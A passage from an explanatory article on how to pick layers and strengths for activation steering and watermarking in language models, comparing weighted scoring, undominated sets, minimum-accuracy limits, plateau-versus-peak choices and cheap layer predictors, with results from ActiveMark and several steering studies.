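| At most 0.5 wrong bits on average, then the largest share with no wrong bits | Block 21 |
| Equal weights, with wrong bits divided by 16 | Block 12 |
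| Equal weights, with wrong bits divided by 32 | Block 13 |

The last two rules add the two rates and subtract the scaled error. Dividing the error by 16 compares it with guessing, and dividing by 32 compares it with getting every bit wrong. Both divisors are reasonable, but they give different winners. A weighted sum is easy to calculate, but it hides choices like that of the divisor. It also lets a high score on one criterion make up for an unacceptable score on another. No set of positive weights would choose block 21, even though it is undominated.

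Listing the undominated layers avoids setting weights and shows what the owner would give up with each choice. But a tiny difference can keep a layer on the list, and adding criteria usually makes the list longer. If the owner will accept up to five wrong bits, as ActiveMark does in its error analysis, the share with no wrong bits matters little. Without that column, block 12 is the only undominated block.

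Setting minimum standards and then maximising one score is usually the easiest rule to defend, because the owner can decide in advance what would make a layer unacceptable. Raj chose the steering strength this way, allowing accuracy to fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three exams. The limit applied to the lower end of a confidence interval as well as to the measured loss.

| Limit on loss | Steering settings chosen | Settings that passed both checks on new data |
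|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

To pass the checks, a setting needed a reliable steering effect and an acceptable loss on all three exams. The test may not have been precise enough for the 1-point limit on loss. If steering changed whether 5% of 1,500 answers were correct, with equal numbers of gains and losses, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy would extend about 1.1 points below zero, and a harmless setting would fail.

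Minimum standards protect only the abilities they cover. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among the three exams, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj also chose the layer before looking at the exam results, so the search couldn't find a layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage. Testing all eight strengths at all 32 layers would have required about 1.1 million exam answers for each behaviour, compared with about 35,000 at one layer. A compromise is to run the exams on only three or four shortlisted layers.

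### When a plateau is safer than a peak

A broad plateau is safer than a narrow peak when the scores are noisy or when conditions may change after the sweep. Suppose one layer scores 0.90 but both its neighbours score 0.50, while elsewhere three adjacent layers each score 0.85. If later training has a one-in-four chance of shifting the whole curve one layer earlier and the same chance of shifting it one layer later, the peak layer would score 0.70 on average, while the middle layer of the plateau would still score 0.85.

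A layer's high score is also less likely to be a fluke if neighbouring layers score well. In ActiveMark's results, blocks 12 and 13 each have a weak neighbour, since the mark failed at block 11 and the results dipped at block 14. Blocks 21 and 22 both work, but the width of that region is unknown because results for blocks 16 to 20 are missing.

A narrow peak is acceptable if repeated runs reproduce it and the model won't change before use. Some good regions are narrow. In a layer sweep, Raj selected layers 11 to 13 for all seven behaviours in Llama 2 and layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5. This agreement across behaviours is unlikely to be due to chance, but the layers differ between the two models, so each model needs its own sweep.

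### When a cheap predictor can narrow the search

A predictor is most useful when each steered run takes a lot of compute and a full sweep of a similar behaviour in the same model has already confirmed the predictor's ranking of layers. Hundia and colleagues' full search tested 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 combinations. Testing only the three layers with the highest discriminability index at the same strengths required 15 combinations.

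The shortcut worked well on average but sometimes missed much better layers. For hallucination in Gemma, the best of the three shortlisted layers reached 76% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the best layer in the full search reached 96%. For survival instinct in Llama's free-text answers, the shortlist's best score was 0.50 and the full search's was 0.76. These tests used only 50 questions and 32 prompts, so the exact gaps are uncertain. It is sensible to add a few widely spaced layers to the shortlist and run the full sweep if one of them scores best.

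*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between steering success and the distance between positive and negative examples. This doesn't rule out using the discriminability index to choose a layer, because the study compared behaviours rather than layers, and the index also accounts for the spread within each group.

Testing fewer layers also reduces the bias from picking the highest score. If all layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 22 would score about 1.9 standard errors above its true value on average, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. This reduction depends on computing the predictor from separate data, because using the same test questions to choose both the shortlist and the winner brings the bias back.
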